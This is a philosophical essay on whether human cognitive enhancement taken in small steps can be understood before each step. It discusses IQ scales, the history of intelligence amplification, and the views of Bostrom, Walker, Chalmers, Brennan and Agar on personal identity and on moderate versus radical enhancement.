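# Improving the human mind in small steps, and whether each step can be understood before it is taken

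## What it means to improve a mind in small steps

Cognitive enhancement is the use of technology to raise a person's memory, attention or reasoning above their usual level. People already do this in mild ways, with coffee, written notes and computers. Some philosophers and engineers think that stronger methods (drugs, implants, genetic changes, working more closely with machines) could eventually raise human intelligence far beyond its present range. A few of them favour a gradual approach, in which a person would take one modest improvement, live with it for a while, and only then decide about the next. The appeal is that someone might understand a small change well enough to choose it sensibly, even if she couldn't understand a huge one. But it is not obvious that anyone can understand even a small change to her own mind in advance, or that many small changes would add up to a large one.

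Suppose a clinic offers a woman of average ability a treatment that will raise her score on an intelligence test by about ten points. She will ask about cost and side effects, and she will also wonder what sort of person she will be afterwards. Say she accepts, lives with the result for a few years, and likes it. The clinic then offers another ten points. She has the same questions as before, but she now has to answer them as someone the first treatment has changed. If it changed her tastes as well as her test score, that may be partly why she wants the second treatment.

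An external aid is a tool outside the body that helps a person think, such as writing, a computer or an AI assistant. Brain augmentation changes the brain itself, through drugs, electrical stimulation, implants, genes or new tissue. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, illustrate the difference with a calculator, which gives its user the right answer without making her any better at arithmetic. They use "intellectual augmentation" to cover both. Ethicists mostly use "enhancement" more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), their debates overwhelmingly concern biological changes to bodies and brains. An engineer and an ethicist who disagree about enhancement can therefore be talking about different things.

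The woman at the clinic can put a tool down and check its answers with the same judgment she had before, whereas an implant may change that judgment. The boundary between the two is blurry, though. A headset that reads the brain's electrical activity and warns its wearer when her attention drifts stays outside the skull, but its purpose is to change how she concentrates.

It also matters who takes the steps. One person might take them all over a very long life, or each generation might take one and leave the next to its children, as *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) proposes. In the second case, nobody has to live through the whole change or recognise herself at the end of it.

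### Four kinds of understanding

"Understanding a step" can mean at least four things, and a person can have some of them without the others.

A person taking a step may know how it works. Caffeine makes people alert by blocking the brain's receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up during waking hours and causes drowsiness. A pharmacologist knows this in detail, but most coffee drinkers seem to manage without knowing it.

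A person considering an improvement to her mind may know what she will think and do afterward. A beginner at chess can predict that after two years of lessons she would beat her present self. She can't predict the moves, because if she could find them now she would already play that well.

Understanding a change to the mind before making it may mean knowing what it will feel like. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a young child who lacks this kind of understanding. The child can hear all about romantic love and still not grasp why adults make such a fuss about it. Bostrom suggests that present-day adults may be in the same position with emotions that no human brain can yet produce.

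Finally, she may know whether the change is good by her present values. Bostrom imagines someone in the early stages of enhancement who gives up weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends, and finds new friends to discuss weightier things with. He thinks this person's life has improved by any reasonable criteria. A woman who loves her old friends could foresee this outcome perfectly and still count it as a loss, and no further facts about the treatment would settle the question for her.

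Writers who disagree about the gradual path often have different kinds of understanding in mind. In an email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) over whether minds far beyond the human are understandable, Hal Finney described a tempting analogy in which such a mind is to a human as a human is to an insect, which has no hope of making sense of human society. This worry is about predicting what the changed person will think and do. Bostrom's essay *Transhumanist Values* makes a similar comparison with chimpanzees, but it concerns experience. Chimpanzees can't grasp what it is like to be human, and humans may be equally unable to imagine realistically what it would be like to be radically enhanced. Answering one of these worries would not necessarily answer the other.

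The philosopher Russell Blackford points out in *Destiny and Desire* (2021) that radical enhancement would alter the standards by which people later judge whether they chose well. He finds it plausible that a person can decide only by the desires and values she has now, though he adds that most people's present values already include some willingness to let those values change. That willingness is enough for ordinary life choices, but Blackford doubts that it is enough for something as drastic as radical enhancement, and he sees this as a reason to proceed incrementally.

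### What an IQ point measures

A ten-point difference in IQ is closer to a difference in rank than to an amount like ten kilograms. Test makers give the same questions to a large sample of people, rank the results, and convert the ranks to scores with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15. Someone who scores 100 has done better than half of their age group. A score of 110 is better than about 75 per cent of the group, 120 is better than about 91 per cent, and 130 is better than about 98 per cent.

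So the first ten points move her ahead of a quarter of the population, while a later ten, from 130 to 140, would move her ahead of only about 2 per cent. The scores don't show whether those two gains are equal in mental power. And if everyone took the treatment, test makers would eventually rank the new population, and the average would again be 100.

Ten steps of ten points would nominally take the woman from 100 to 200. Only about one person in 76 billion scores 200 or more on a bell curve with this spread, and 76 billion is roughly nine times the number of people alive, so test makers would have nobody to compare her with. A score of 300 would correspond to about one person in 10⁴⁰. Minds far more capable than today's cleverest people may one day exist, but "an IQ of 300" has no settled meaning because there is no population in which to rank them. The phrase does have some meaning under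 an older scoring method, which divides a child's mental age by her actual age and multiplies by 100. By that method, a four-year-old who performs like a typical twelve-year-old scores 300. The method doesn't help with adults, because nobody knows how a thirty-year-old with a mental age of ninety ought to perform.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby observed in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) that testers found few people with IQs above 150 and none above 200, and concluded that human intellect is as bounded as human muscle. The conclusion may be right, but the missing scores are poor evidence for it. A scale that converts ranks into a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 puts almost no one above 200, however much people differ in intelligence.

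Ashby then compared intellectual power with physical power. A modern workman, he wrote, commands a thousand horsepower, though his own muscles supply about a tenth of one. A thinker amplified by the same ratio, ten thousand, would bring to his problems "an I.Q. of a million". This is fine as a flourish, but the arithmetic multiplies an IQ of 100 as if it were a quantity of something, which it isn't.

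External aids create another problem for the scale. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that a human with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get the top mark on any written intelligence test. If so, that mark would describe the person and the workstation together, and the person might score the same as before without the workstation.

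Even if the woman's ten-point gain is real, it might come with a loss that no intelligence test would detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biomedical enhancements involve trade-offs because they target particular traits rather than whole persons: a drug that made people more altruistic might leave them worse at looking after themselves.

### How far is far?

Because test scores stop being useful so early, philosophers mostly distinguish small changes from large ones by comparing them with what humans can currently do. The most widely used distinction comes from the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), which defends modest improvement and opposes anything much bigger. His definition, which Blackford quotes, says that moderate enhancement improves significant abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for humans,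 while radical enhancement improves them to "levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". In an earlier book, Agar wrote that radical enhancement would take people dramatically beyond the intellect of Albert Einstein, the speed of Usain Bolt, or the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997.

Agar's line depends on the level a person reaches, not on how much she improves to reach it. A treatment that raised someone's IQ from 90 to 150 would transform her life, but it would still be moderate enhancement, because other people already think that well. For someone already at the top of the human range, even a small improvement would exceed the level any human has reached. A small step for the person taking it is therefore not the same as a moderate enhancement in Agar's sense, though the two often coincide.

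The word "currently" is also a problem, because the baseline it refers to moves. The reviewer of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews pointed out that computers have already raised human intellectual capabilities to a degree that would have looked radical at the end of the eighteenth century. He asked whether an Agar of that time, imagining those machines, could have justifiably condemned them. A fair reply is that computers are external aids, and the people using them have much the same brains as their ancestors. But the problem of the moving baseline remains. If people raise the human range a little at a time, steps that are each moderate by the standards of their day can add up to a change that is radical by the standards of the first day.

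Bostrom calls the far end of such improvement a posthuman capacity, which he defines as "a general central capacity greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human" without new technology. He names three such capacities: healthspan (the ability to stay healthy and active), cognition and emotion. A being needs only one of them to count as posthuman, so a person of ordinary intellect who stayed vigorous for several centuries would qualify. His idea of cognition is much wider than what an IQ test covers, since it includes the capacity to appreciate music, humour or mathematics as well as memory, reasoning and attention.

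None of these terms covers whether the person at the end of a series of enhancements is still, in the sense that matters to her, the person who began it. One common approach to that question uses psychological connectedness, meaning the direct links of memory, intention and character between a person at two different times. Connectedness comes in degrees and can fade. A woman may remember being twenty very well when she is forty, and being forty very well when she is sixty, yet at sixty have little left of the twenty-year-old. The same could happen over a series of enhancements, with strong links across every step but weak ones between the first stage and the last.

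The philosopher Walter Glannon, whose argument Bostrom discusses, thought that such links could not span 200 years and that so long a life would therefore be undesirable. Bostrom disagrees, but he thinks it is most plausible that a person survives her own enhancement if, among other conditions, the change is gradual and she freely and competently chooses each step. It is hard to see how she could choose competently without at least some of the four kinds of understanding.

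### The early history of intelligence amplification

*Calculating Cognitive Augmentation* (Fulbright, 2022) traces mechanical help with thinking from the abacus through Blaise Pascal's calculator of the 1640s to the Memex, a machine for storing and linking documents that the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined in the 1940s. Ashby's 1956 paper turned the idea of mechanical help with thinking into a general theory.

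Ashby started from the premise that generating possible answers is easy, since any random process can do it, and that intelligence lies in selecting the right one. He argued that selection can be amplified, just as a stoker amplifies his strength by shovelling a little coal that drives a factory. To show how a small selection can lead to a larger one, he described a man who wants a plumber and knows only two. Choosing between them is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

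Ashby also described a working device, the Homeostat, made of four interacting boxes of components. Whenever its needles strayed from the centre, it switched from one setting to another, among about 300,000 random combinations, until the needles came to rest there. Ashby, who designed it, knew how it worked but had not foreseen which combinations would succeed.

Ashby wanted a system "whose selectivity, and therefore whose intelligence, exceeds that of its designer". Fulbright reads him as describing aids that make a person more efficient while the human does all the thinking, which doesn't fit his text very well. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* follows Ashby in its definition and gives the example of a chess program that comes to make better decisions than its programmer could. Such an amplifier gives its owner a better answer but doesn't necessarily improve her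 mind, and people have used "amplification" for both ever since.

The next two pioneers gave the person a more central role. In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a symbiosis between humans and computers, in which each would make up for what the other lacked. According to Fulbright, the machine was to do the preparatory work and the human was to do the thinking that followed. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a framework that treated the human being as one component of a larger system, together with language, tools, methods and training. On that view, improving any component improves the system's ability to solve problems, even if the brain stays the same. Engelbart also hoped his group could use each round of tools to build the next.

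In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described how machines could keep improving without people designing them. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

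Vinge's 1993 essay brought the two lines of thought together. It listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, people could become so closely linked to computers that they would count as superhuman, or biology could improve the human brain. Most people who spoke of superhuman intelligence had an AI project in mind. Vinge called the alternative approach, through networks and interfaces, Intelligence Amplification, and complained that even the people developing it mostly didn't recognize it as a route to superhuman intelligence. He thought it was very likely easier than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, and building on a working mind should be easier than working out what a mind is and then constructing one. If he was right, people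 could improve their minds a great deal without understanding how they work.

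## The case for reaching a posthuman mind gradually

Vinge asked how superhuman intelligence might come about, while Bostrom asks whether it would be good for anyone to have it. His 2008 essay defends two claims, that some posthuman lives would be very good and that it could be good for most people alive today to end up living one. The second claim needs its own argument. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than an ordinary man, whom Bostrom calls Joe Bloggs, but turning into Haydn wouldn't obviously be good for Bloggs, because he might no longer exist to enjoy it. Bostrom leaves aside cost, side effects, feasibility and harm to society, so even if both claims are true, it doesn't follow that anyone should try to become posthuman.

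### From a better knee to a 170th birthday

Bostrom describes the change as a two-stage story about the reader. In the first stage, the improvements are pleasant and familiar. A sore knee heals. Difficult material starts to make sense, and the reader is astonished by how many of her beliefs she never checked against the evidence. She hears structure in music that she used to miss. She plays saxophone in a jazz band instead of watching four hours of television a day, and she still enjoys her gossip magazines, though in a different way. All her abilities are still within the natural human range, so she has plenty of people to talk to.

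In the later stage, she has just turned 170. She has invented new art forms, and she listens to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad piped music. She and her friends speak a language descended from English, in which they share thoughts that no unenhanced person could have. Their favourite game combines dance, humour, virtual reality and several abilities that nobody has yet, and it is more fun than anything she did in her first hundred years.

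Beyond this, Bostrom admits, "our ability to concretely imagine what it might be like trails off". That fits his comparison of present-day adults with children who can't grasp romantic love. But the difficulty starts earlier than he concedes. He describes the 170-year-old's life almost entirely by comparison (better than Mozart, more fun than anything before), so readers learn how good it is supposed to be but not what it is. The story also skips the century or so between the two stages, which is the part a gradualist most needs.

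Bostrom's first reason for thinking that the part of a posthuman mind nobody can imagine would be good is that people with more of an ability tend to want more of it. The musically gifted usually work harder at music than people with no ear for it. If extra ability were worth less and less, as an extra hundred dollars is worth less to a millionaire, he would expect the opposite. It would also be odd if the benefits ran out exactly where the present human range ends. He acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal. He also notes in a footnote that gifted people may have become gifted because they cared more to begin with, in which case their eagerness reflects their tastes rather than the value of the gift. This objection deserves more weight than he gives it, because on a gradual path the people who recommend each further step will mostly be people who liked the earlier ones.

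Bostrom's other reason is an analogy. A tribe has lived in a deep, narrow valley for as long as anyone remembers. A sage climbs the ridge and returns to report plains, lakes, forests and the sea stretching to the horizon. He tells the tribe it is reasonable to suppose that so large a country holds resources of enormous value. Bostrom thinks the possible ways of living open to posthumans outnumber the human ones by a similar margin, and that it would show a lack of imagination to suppose the best were all human ones.

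This is a good argument for exploring, but it gives little support to any particular route. A country that size probably has some dreadful places, and Bostrom agrees that some posthuman lives would be wretched. The villagers could send someone a day's walk out and have her come back to describe what she found, but a person who has enhanced her own mind may not be able to undo the change, or to describe it in words the others understand.

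### Growing up as a precedent

Growing up changes a person's mind enormously. An adult has far greater intellectual powers than she had as a baby and quite different emotions, and she has lost a few abilities, such as picking up a new language without an accent. Bostrom uses this comparison against critics who doubt that a person could survive becoming posthuman. If their standard for remaining the same person is loose enough to count the baby and the adult as one, then someone who becomes posthuman through a change no deeper than growing up should also count as surviving. If the standard is strict enough to rule that out, it also implies that the baby does not survive into adulthood, yet nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune for a child. Bostrom adds that if people normally matured into posthumans, they would pity anyone who failed to, as they now pity a child who fails to develop.

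Comparing the change to a baby growing up seems a good reply to the idea that profound change is bad in itself. It is much less help to someone deciding whether to change, because a baby can't weigh up adulthood and choose it. The comparison shows that a person can benefit from a change she couldn't have understood beforehand. That is some comfort, but it doesn't give her a way to choose.

Older children can form some idea of adulthood because they live among adults, a point Blackford emphasizes. Someone who wants to be a doctor can likewise watch doctors and get a rough, perhaps naive, idea of how medicine is likely to change her. Blackford borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration, where a person tries to grow into a way of life, and adventure, like that of a young American who sets off for Europe to "find herself". Radical enhancement is at present an adventure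 at best, because nobody has done it and there are no role models. This gives Blackford a second reason to favor moderate steps, with "successive stocktakes" along the way. Small steps would in time supply role models, since someone considering the fifth step could meet people who had taken it.

### Seven conditions for staying oneself

Bostrom thinks the case that a person survives her own enhancement is strongest when seven conditions hold. As an example, suppose the woman at the clinic takes a memory treatment once a year for twenty years. Each treatment makes her slightly better at remembering new events, and by the end she can recall almost any conversation from the past two decades as clearly as most people recall this morning's.

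(a) The change adds or strengthens capacities without making her give any up. Forgetting is useful, so a treatment that improves recall could also take something from her. Bostrom himself says it isn't obvious how much forgetting is desirable, and García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández (2025), in *Differentiating Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, ask what life would be like for someone who constantly relived a heartbreak. The treatment meets this condition only if she can still forget.

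(b) The change is gradual and takes a long time. Twenty years is fine.

(c) She chooses each step freely and competently. If her employer will sack her for refusing, she isn't choosing freely. Competence is harder to judge. By the tenth year she has nine treatments to learn from, which is more than most patients have, though the tenth might still surprise her.

(d) The new capacities mostly leave her able to use the old ones from time to time. But she used to enjoy rereading detective novels once she had forgotten who the murderer was, and she can't do that any more. Losing one pleasure hardly matters, though losing many would.

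(e) She keeps her old memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions. The treatment affects only how she remembers new events, so her childhood memories are as vivid or as dim as before. Her desires, however, depend on how living with such a memory affects her.

(f) She keeps many of her old relationships. She has a word-for-word record of her quarrels with her husband, who remembers them only vaguely, and some marriages would survive this difference.

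(g) The change fits the story of her life and her idea of herself. It fits well if she is a historian who has always envied her colleagues' memories, but it may not if she has always prided herself on not bearing grudges.

None of the seven conditions limits how good a person's memory may finally become. Much of their appeal is that someone could, in principle, meet them all and still end up with a posthuman capacity. Bostrom doesn't insist on every condition. He thinks it would be unfair to hold technology to a stricter standard than migration, a change of career or a religious conversion.

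However, "many" in (e) and (f) could apply to each year's treatment or to the whole transformation. If she kept nine-tenths of her remaining original desires through each of the twenty treatments, she would keep "many" every year but finish with only about 12 per cent of her original desires. Bostrom's wording suggests that he means the whole transformation, which is the more demanding reading.

Even someone who would survive becoming posthuman might have good reason to refuse. Bostrom gives the example of a Mr Bloggs, whose deepest commitment is to his wife, and one of her central wishes is that he never become posthuman. The change might well be bad for him, all things considered. Bostrom treats this as a special case, because most people are committed to projects and other people, and they could often honour those commitments better if they were healthier and cleverer.

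He is more dismissive of the idea that a human being can flourish only in a human way of life, as a clover can flourish only as a clover and would gain nothing by becoming a rhododendron. A plant has interests only in a loose sense, whereas a person can take an interest in becoming something else, just as someone who farms now isn't obliged to keep farming.

### Aristotle's friend and Dave's silicon neurons

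The philosopher Mark Walker (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, finds the worry about identity in Aristotle, who asked whether a man should wish for his friend to become a god. Godhood may be the best thing there is, but if the friend wouldn't be the same person afterwards, the man would be wishing for a god to replace him.

Walker points out that if becoming posthuman ends the life of the woman who chose it, she has consented to dying and leaving her body to a new person, not to being posthuman. The new person has consented to nothing. Defenders of enhancement often appeal to people's right to do as they please with their own bodies, but that right ends when the person ceases to exist.

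Walker's reply begins with a man who has a flesh-eating disease. Scientists replace his legs with prosthetics that work just as well, and later his stomach and his heart. When the disease reaches his brain, they replace his neurons a few at a time. Eventually nothing biological is left of him, so he is no longer a member of *Homo sapiens*, but everyone who knows him considers him the same man. Anyone who says that a person must stay in her species to survive has to explain why this case is not a counterexample.

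Walker also suspects that Aristotle's example is persuasive partly because readers picture the friend turning into a god in an instant. If the friend grew wiser over decades, too slowly for anyone to notice from one day to the next, the change would seem no stranger than a fertilised egg growing into an adult. Walker calls this view "gradualism" and applies it to an operation that would graft new neurons into the neocortex, the outer part of the brain responsible for much higher thinking. He concludes that if adding too many at once would end the patient's existence, she has no right to an overnight upgrade, but she can still claim a right to a long series of small operations.

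Walker then questions whether speed matters at all. He imagines an island people whose babies turn overnight, at two days old, into full-grown adults who already know the language and customs. The islanders could sensibly say that the baby and the adult are the same individual. Walker asks whether slow change seems safer only because people are used to it, and he claims only to have hinted at some answers. If the answer is yes, going slowly may do little to preserve identity, and its main benefit would be the chance to assess each change before making the next.

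In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) states the replacement argument more rigorously. He imagines surgeons replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job, though nobody can build such a circuit today. They replace another 1 per cent each month, and after a hundred months his brain is entirely silicon. We would naturally say that each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's. If so, the Dave at the end is the same person as the Dave at the beginning, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

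A critic could say that one of the replacements killed Chalmers. He would then divide that replacement into smaller and smaller ones until the critic had to say that swapping a single neuron can kill a person. If that were true, people might be dying constantly without anyone noticing, because brain cells die all the time.

This is of little use to Dave if the silicon version has no experiences. Chalmers considers two ways Dave could lose consciousness as his neurons are replaced. It might vanish at a single replacement, but then swapping one tiny component would have to end it. It might instead fade, so that halfway through Dave sees only in black and white, for example. But the circuits do just what his neurons did, so he would still insist that everything looked normal, and he would be wildly wrong about his own mind. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that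 Dave most likely stays conscious throughout.

He expects that most people will agree once their friends and relatives have been through it and seem fine. They probably will, but seeming fine isn't much evidence, because Dave would, by design, seem fine whether he was conscious or not.

The main objection to the argument about identity is that it resembles the sorites puzzle, in which removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, yet eventually no heap is left. Survival may likewise come in degrees. Each Dave would survive almost completely as the next month's Dave, less completely as the one a year later, and hardly at all as the hundredth. On this view, the surgeons kill him very slowly. Chalmers answers that the matter in everyone's brain is replaced over the years, so if gradual replacement is a slow death, ordinary life may be one too.

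That answer counters the view that survival depends on keeping the same matter. It is weak against the view that a person is a living organism, because the body ordinarily replaces living tissue with living tissue. Philosophers disagree about personal identity. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 of them in which 34 per cent leaned towards a psychological account and 17 per cent towards a biological one. Asked about a machine that destroys a person and rebuilds her elsewhere from new matter, 38 per cent leaned towards calling it survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death.

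Chalmers briefly extends the conclusion to enhancement. If someone overhauls his mind one component at a time, and each stage is reasonably continuous with the last in its psychology, Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that the original person survives. This is a bigger jump than it looks, because an enhancement is meant to change the mind. Dave's replacements seem harmless because each new part behaves exactly like the old one, so his mind never changes. The silicon case therefore gives fairly good support to the claim that a person can survive a complete change of material, if it is slow enough. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a person can survive a complete change of mind, because there the differences accumulate and the idea that survival comes in degrees is most plausible.

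### Brennan's climb, one generation at a time

Unlike Bostrom, Walker and Chalmers, Brennan doesn't rely on one person changing enormously. He finds Agar's objections to radical enhancement compelling, for instance that people would lose touch with their past selves and with much that they value. But he thinks the objections apply to what he calls "radically enhancing effects", meaning huge changes to a person, and not to a very high level of ability as such. If a society could reach that level without anyone undergoing a huge change, the objections would mostly no longer apply.

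Under Brennan's "weak transhumanism", a society adopts a moderate enhancement and then waits, for something like a generation, until the raised level has become normal. Scientists watch for trouble while it waits. The society then debates the matter again, and everyone has a say in whether to take another moderate step. It can stop at any point. If it keeps going, it could eventually reach a level that would have been radical for the people who started, though Brennan doesn't promise that it will. His rule is that the society chooses a moderate step over a radical one, and takes no step if only a radical one is available.

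An unenhanced child born into the tenth generation would need ten enhancements to keep up, which would be a radical change for her even if it was routine for everyone else. Brennan adds three caveats to address this difficulty.

- Any new enhancement has to be moderate in comparison with the recipient's own baseline.
- Doctors take that baseline at the age of two or later.
- Some enhancements have to come before birth or in early childhood, so that they don't push anyone too far above her baseline.

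He chooses two because a child younger than that has only a rudimentary sense of self and hardly any values. People also generally remember nothing from before their third birthday, so a large change at that age would destroy very little.

In one schedule that would satisfy the caveats, each generation gives its children the enhancements it already has, and the children add one more when they grow up.

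| Generation | Enhancements before birth or in infancy | Enhancements as an adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Tenth | 9 | 1 | 10 |

If generations are thirty years apart, the tenth enhancement arrives about 270 years after the first. Nobody receives more than one enhancement after infancy, and parents pass on only those they have lived with themselves. This helps people understand each step, because parents know from experience what they are choosing for their child. Their experience is an imperfect guide, though, because a treatment for adults and a genetic change to an embryo might be quite different, even if both were supposed to produce the same improvement.

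The child also doesn't choose. Walker thinks experiments on adult volunteers are less troubling than experiments on children or embryos, because if something goes horribly wrong, the adult at least wanted to take part. Brennan's plan requires experiments on children or embryos. The three caveats alone would also let doctors give a baby all ten enhancements at once, since nothing before the age of two counts. Only the separate rule about moderate steps prevents this.

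Brennan makes one exception to that rule. Some groups might refuse enhancement for generations, as the Amish refuse much modern technology, and a member who then wanted to catch up would have to change radically. Brennan would allow this after a full assessment and proper consent, on the model of voluntary euthanasia, and he says that she may choose to "psychologically euthanise" herself. Although he supports enhancement, he accepts that a person who makes the whole change at once might not survive it.

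Brennan also considers whether repeated small steps might cause a sudden change. He thinks a runaway explosion of intelligence in humans would require uploading minds to computers, which his rules already exclude as a radical step. An unknown biological or social threshold is harder to dismiss. He compares it with tipping points in the climate and argues that enhancement would be easier to control, because whole economies depend on activities that constantly emit greenhouse gases, whereas the society he describes would pause between steps and could stop. He grants that a threshold might still exist and that people might cross it.

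The pauses would help if the early steps gave some warning, but if the effect appeared only past the threshold, people would find out by crossing it. Brennan also expects the long gaps to keep society from coming to rely on enhancement, which seems optimistic, since smartphones became hard to live without in much less than a generation.

The sorites puzzle comes up for him too. If nobody can say how many moderate enhancements make a radical one, perhaps the word "radical" has no clear meaning. Brennan replies that people can recognise a heap without knowing the number of grains, and that there are clear cases of radical enhancement, such as telepathy, running at 100 miles an hour or living for a thousand years. He lists four signs of one:

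- It gives people an ability that no unenhanced human could have.
- It starts a serious debate about whether they have a different moral status.
- It greatly changes what they are vulnerable to.
- It leaves the enhanced and the unenhanced unable to relate to each other.

He considers only the first of these necessary, and even that one isn't sufficient. The record for a standing vertical jump is 5.4 feet, and someone who could jump ten feet would be doing the impossible without seeming especially radical. This is enough to show that the word "radical" means something, but not to settle how a government should treat a borderline proposal. Brennan's rule against radical steps depends on someone deciding every time whether a step is radical.

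### Who makes the climb

Under Brennan's plan, the woman at the clinic takes one step and remains moderately enhanced until she dies. Her descendants may be posthuman three centuries later, but she only has to understand the next step up from her own life, not theirs. Brennan thinks she could, because each step is small enough for veridical engagement, Agar's term for imagining an achievement accurately enough to value it from the inside.

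Bostrom's seven conditions hardly apply to Brennan's plan. They require someone to keep her memories and many of her old friends, and a descendant in the tenth generation has neither. Nobody would say that the woman had become that descendant, so Brennan's argument doesn't depend on whether Walker and Chalmers are right about survival. But it also offers nothing to a woman who hopes to be posthuman herself. Brennan says each person could have only a limited number of enhancements, and he expects most transhumanists to find the plan unappealing because they are unlikely to live to see the benefits.

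Brennan accepts that something would be lost along the way. People today care much less about what *Homo erectus* did than about their own history, and enhanced people may come to feel the same about us. He thinks this loss is acceptable for the sake of progress, because every generation will have had the chance to stop.

Searches turned up no published reply to Brennan's argument, though there may be one. The philosopher John Danaher has criticised "weak transhumanism", but he was addressing Stefan Lorenz Sorgner's position of that name. García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández cite Brennan only in passing, but they say transhumanists would not object to small, slow modifications that made the goal more achievable, because transhumanists want the species to surpass itself. This is in tension with Brennan's prediction that most transhumanists will be disappointed. A given transhumanist's reaction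 probably depends on whether they care more about the future of the species or about living to see it.

Blackford, who proposed the route through moderate steps before Brennan did, is content for the task to take more than one generation, and compares it to building a medieval cathedral. But Bostrom's second claim was that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now living, and for that someone now living would have to go through all the steps.

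## The case for stopping after modest gains

Agar would advise anyone now living to stop well short of the last step. He regards enhancement as a good thing that people can have too much of. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argued against four advocates of radical enhancement, including Bostrom; the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argues that technology will let people escape their biology; and Aubrey de Grey, who calls for therapies against ageing. The arguments that bear most directly on a gradual path come from *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). Most of them concern whether radical enhancement would be good for the person who undergoes it.

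### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Agar begins with sport, as Danaher recounts in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014). When Haile Gebrselassie won the Berlin marathon in 2008 in just under two hours and four minutes, people started arguing about whether anyone would soon break two hours. Agar then imagines runners with respirocytes in their blood, tiny robots that the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas has proposed to replace haemoglobin. These runners could sprint for 15 minutes or more, so the organisers might have to lengthen the race to 262 miles to make it hard. Agar expects people to find this race less exciting than Gebrselassie's.

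Agar's better example is chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second, but chess fans still prefer to follow human players. An amateur can read Kasparov's notes on his games and understand what he was trying to do. Kasparov once played about as well as she does now, presumably when he was very young. She can't put herself in Deep Blue's place in the same way. Agar's explanation draws on simulation theory, a view in psychology that people understand each other by running something like the other person's thinking in their own heads. On his account, when people can't do that, they can't engage accurately with the achievement and don't much care about it.

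Agar also borrows Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between external and internal goods, which Davies (2016) explains with chess in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*. Prize money and fame are external goods because a player could get them in other ways, while the internal goods of chess come only from playing it. A radically enhanced player would win more money, at least until her opponents caught up, but she might lose some of what made the game worth playing. If a chip in her brain did Deep Blue's calculations for her, she would also miss the experience of developing her talent over years, as Kasparov did.

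Danaher agrees with Agar about computer chess but not about the marathon. He can imagine running very fast and running for a very long time, so he doesn't see why he couldn't imagine doing both at once. He also objects that Agar has described a quirk of human psychology without showing that anyone ought to be guided by it. That seems right. A feat that bores people today isn't therefore worthless to someone who can perform it, and Agar accepts this. For boredom to be a reason to refuse enhancement, he needs the further claim that people should judge the choice by the values they have today.

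### A future self with other interests

The case for that claim starts with memory. According to Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Agar relies on the finding that the brain stores an outline of the past and fills in the rest from what the person now knows and cares about. In his last years with Alzheimer's disease, Ronald Reagan reportedly forgot that he had been president. Agar speculates that the outlines of those memories may have survived after Reagan lost the background knowledge needed to fill them in.

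Radical enhancement might have a similar effect for a different reason. The enhanced woman could look up anything she had ever done, but she would seldom want to. Danaher gives the example of a 120-kilometre bicycle ride he had taken that morning. He was proud of it, but a radically enhanced Danaher would think it no more worth remembering than a stroll. Agar's example is Anaplian, a character in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*, who leaves a society with sixteenth-century technology, acquires superhuman abilities, and cares less and less about who she used to be. Anaplian is weak evidence, because she is fictional and her patriarchal society gave her other reasons to want to forget it.

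Agar claims only that radical enhancement might cut people off from their pasts in this way, and that it would be wise to avoid the risk. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers that an enhancement might just as well strengthen the links between memories, and that there is little evidence either way. I expect Agar's prediction to hold for some projects and fail for others. For example, someone who becomes a much better mathematician may find her school prizes trivial but still remember her father's funeral.

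If the enhanced woman is happy with her new interests, it may seem odd to count the change as a loss. Agar replies with an example from the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people's minds and bodies while they sleep. The victims keep their memories but lose love, ambition and faith. They feel much better without them and try to convert everyone else. Agar doesn't think being one of these creatures is objectively bad, but he thinks a human being would be making a mistake to become one, even if she knew she would be glad afterwards. Agar (2014) makes the same point about chimpanzees in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*. He writes that there is nothing inferior about being one, but that given what he values, it would be wrong for him to turn into one.

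This is the best part of Agar's case because it explains why the enthusiasm of people who have already changed isn't conclusive for someone who hasn't. But by the time the woman at the clinic has her second treatment, the first may have partly shaped her values. Judging by those values protects what she cares about now, but not what she cared about before she started.

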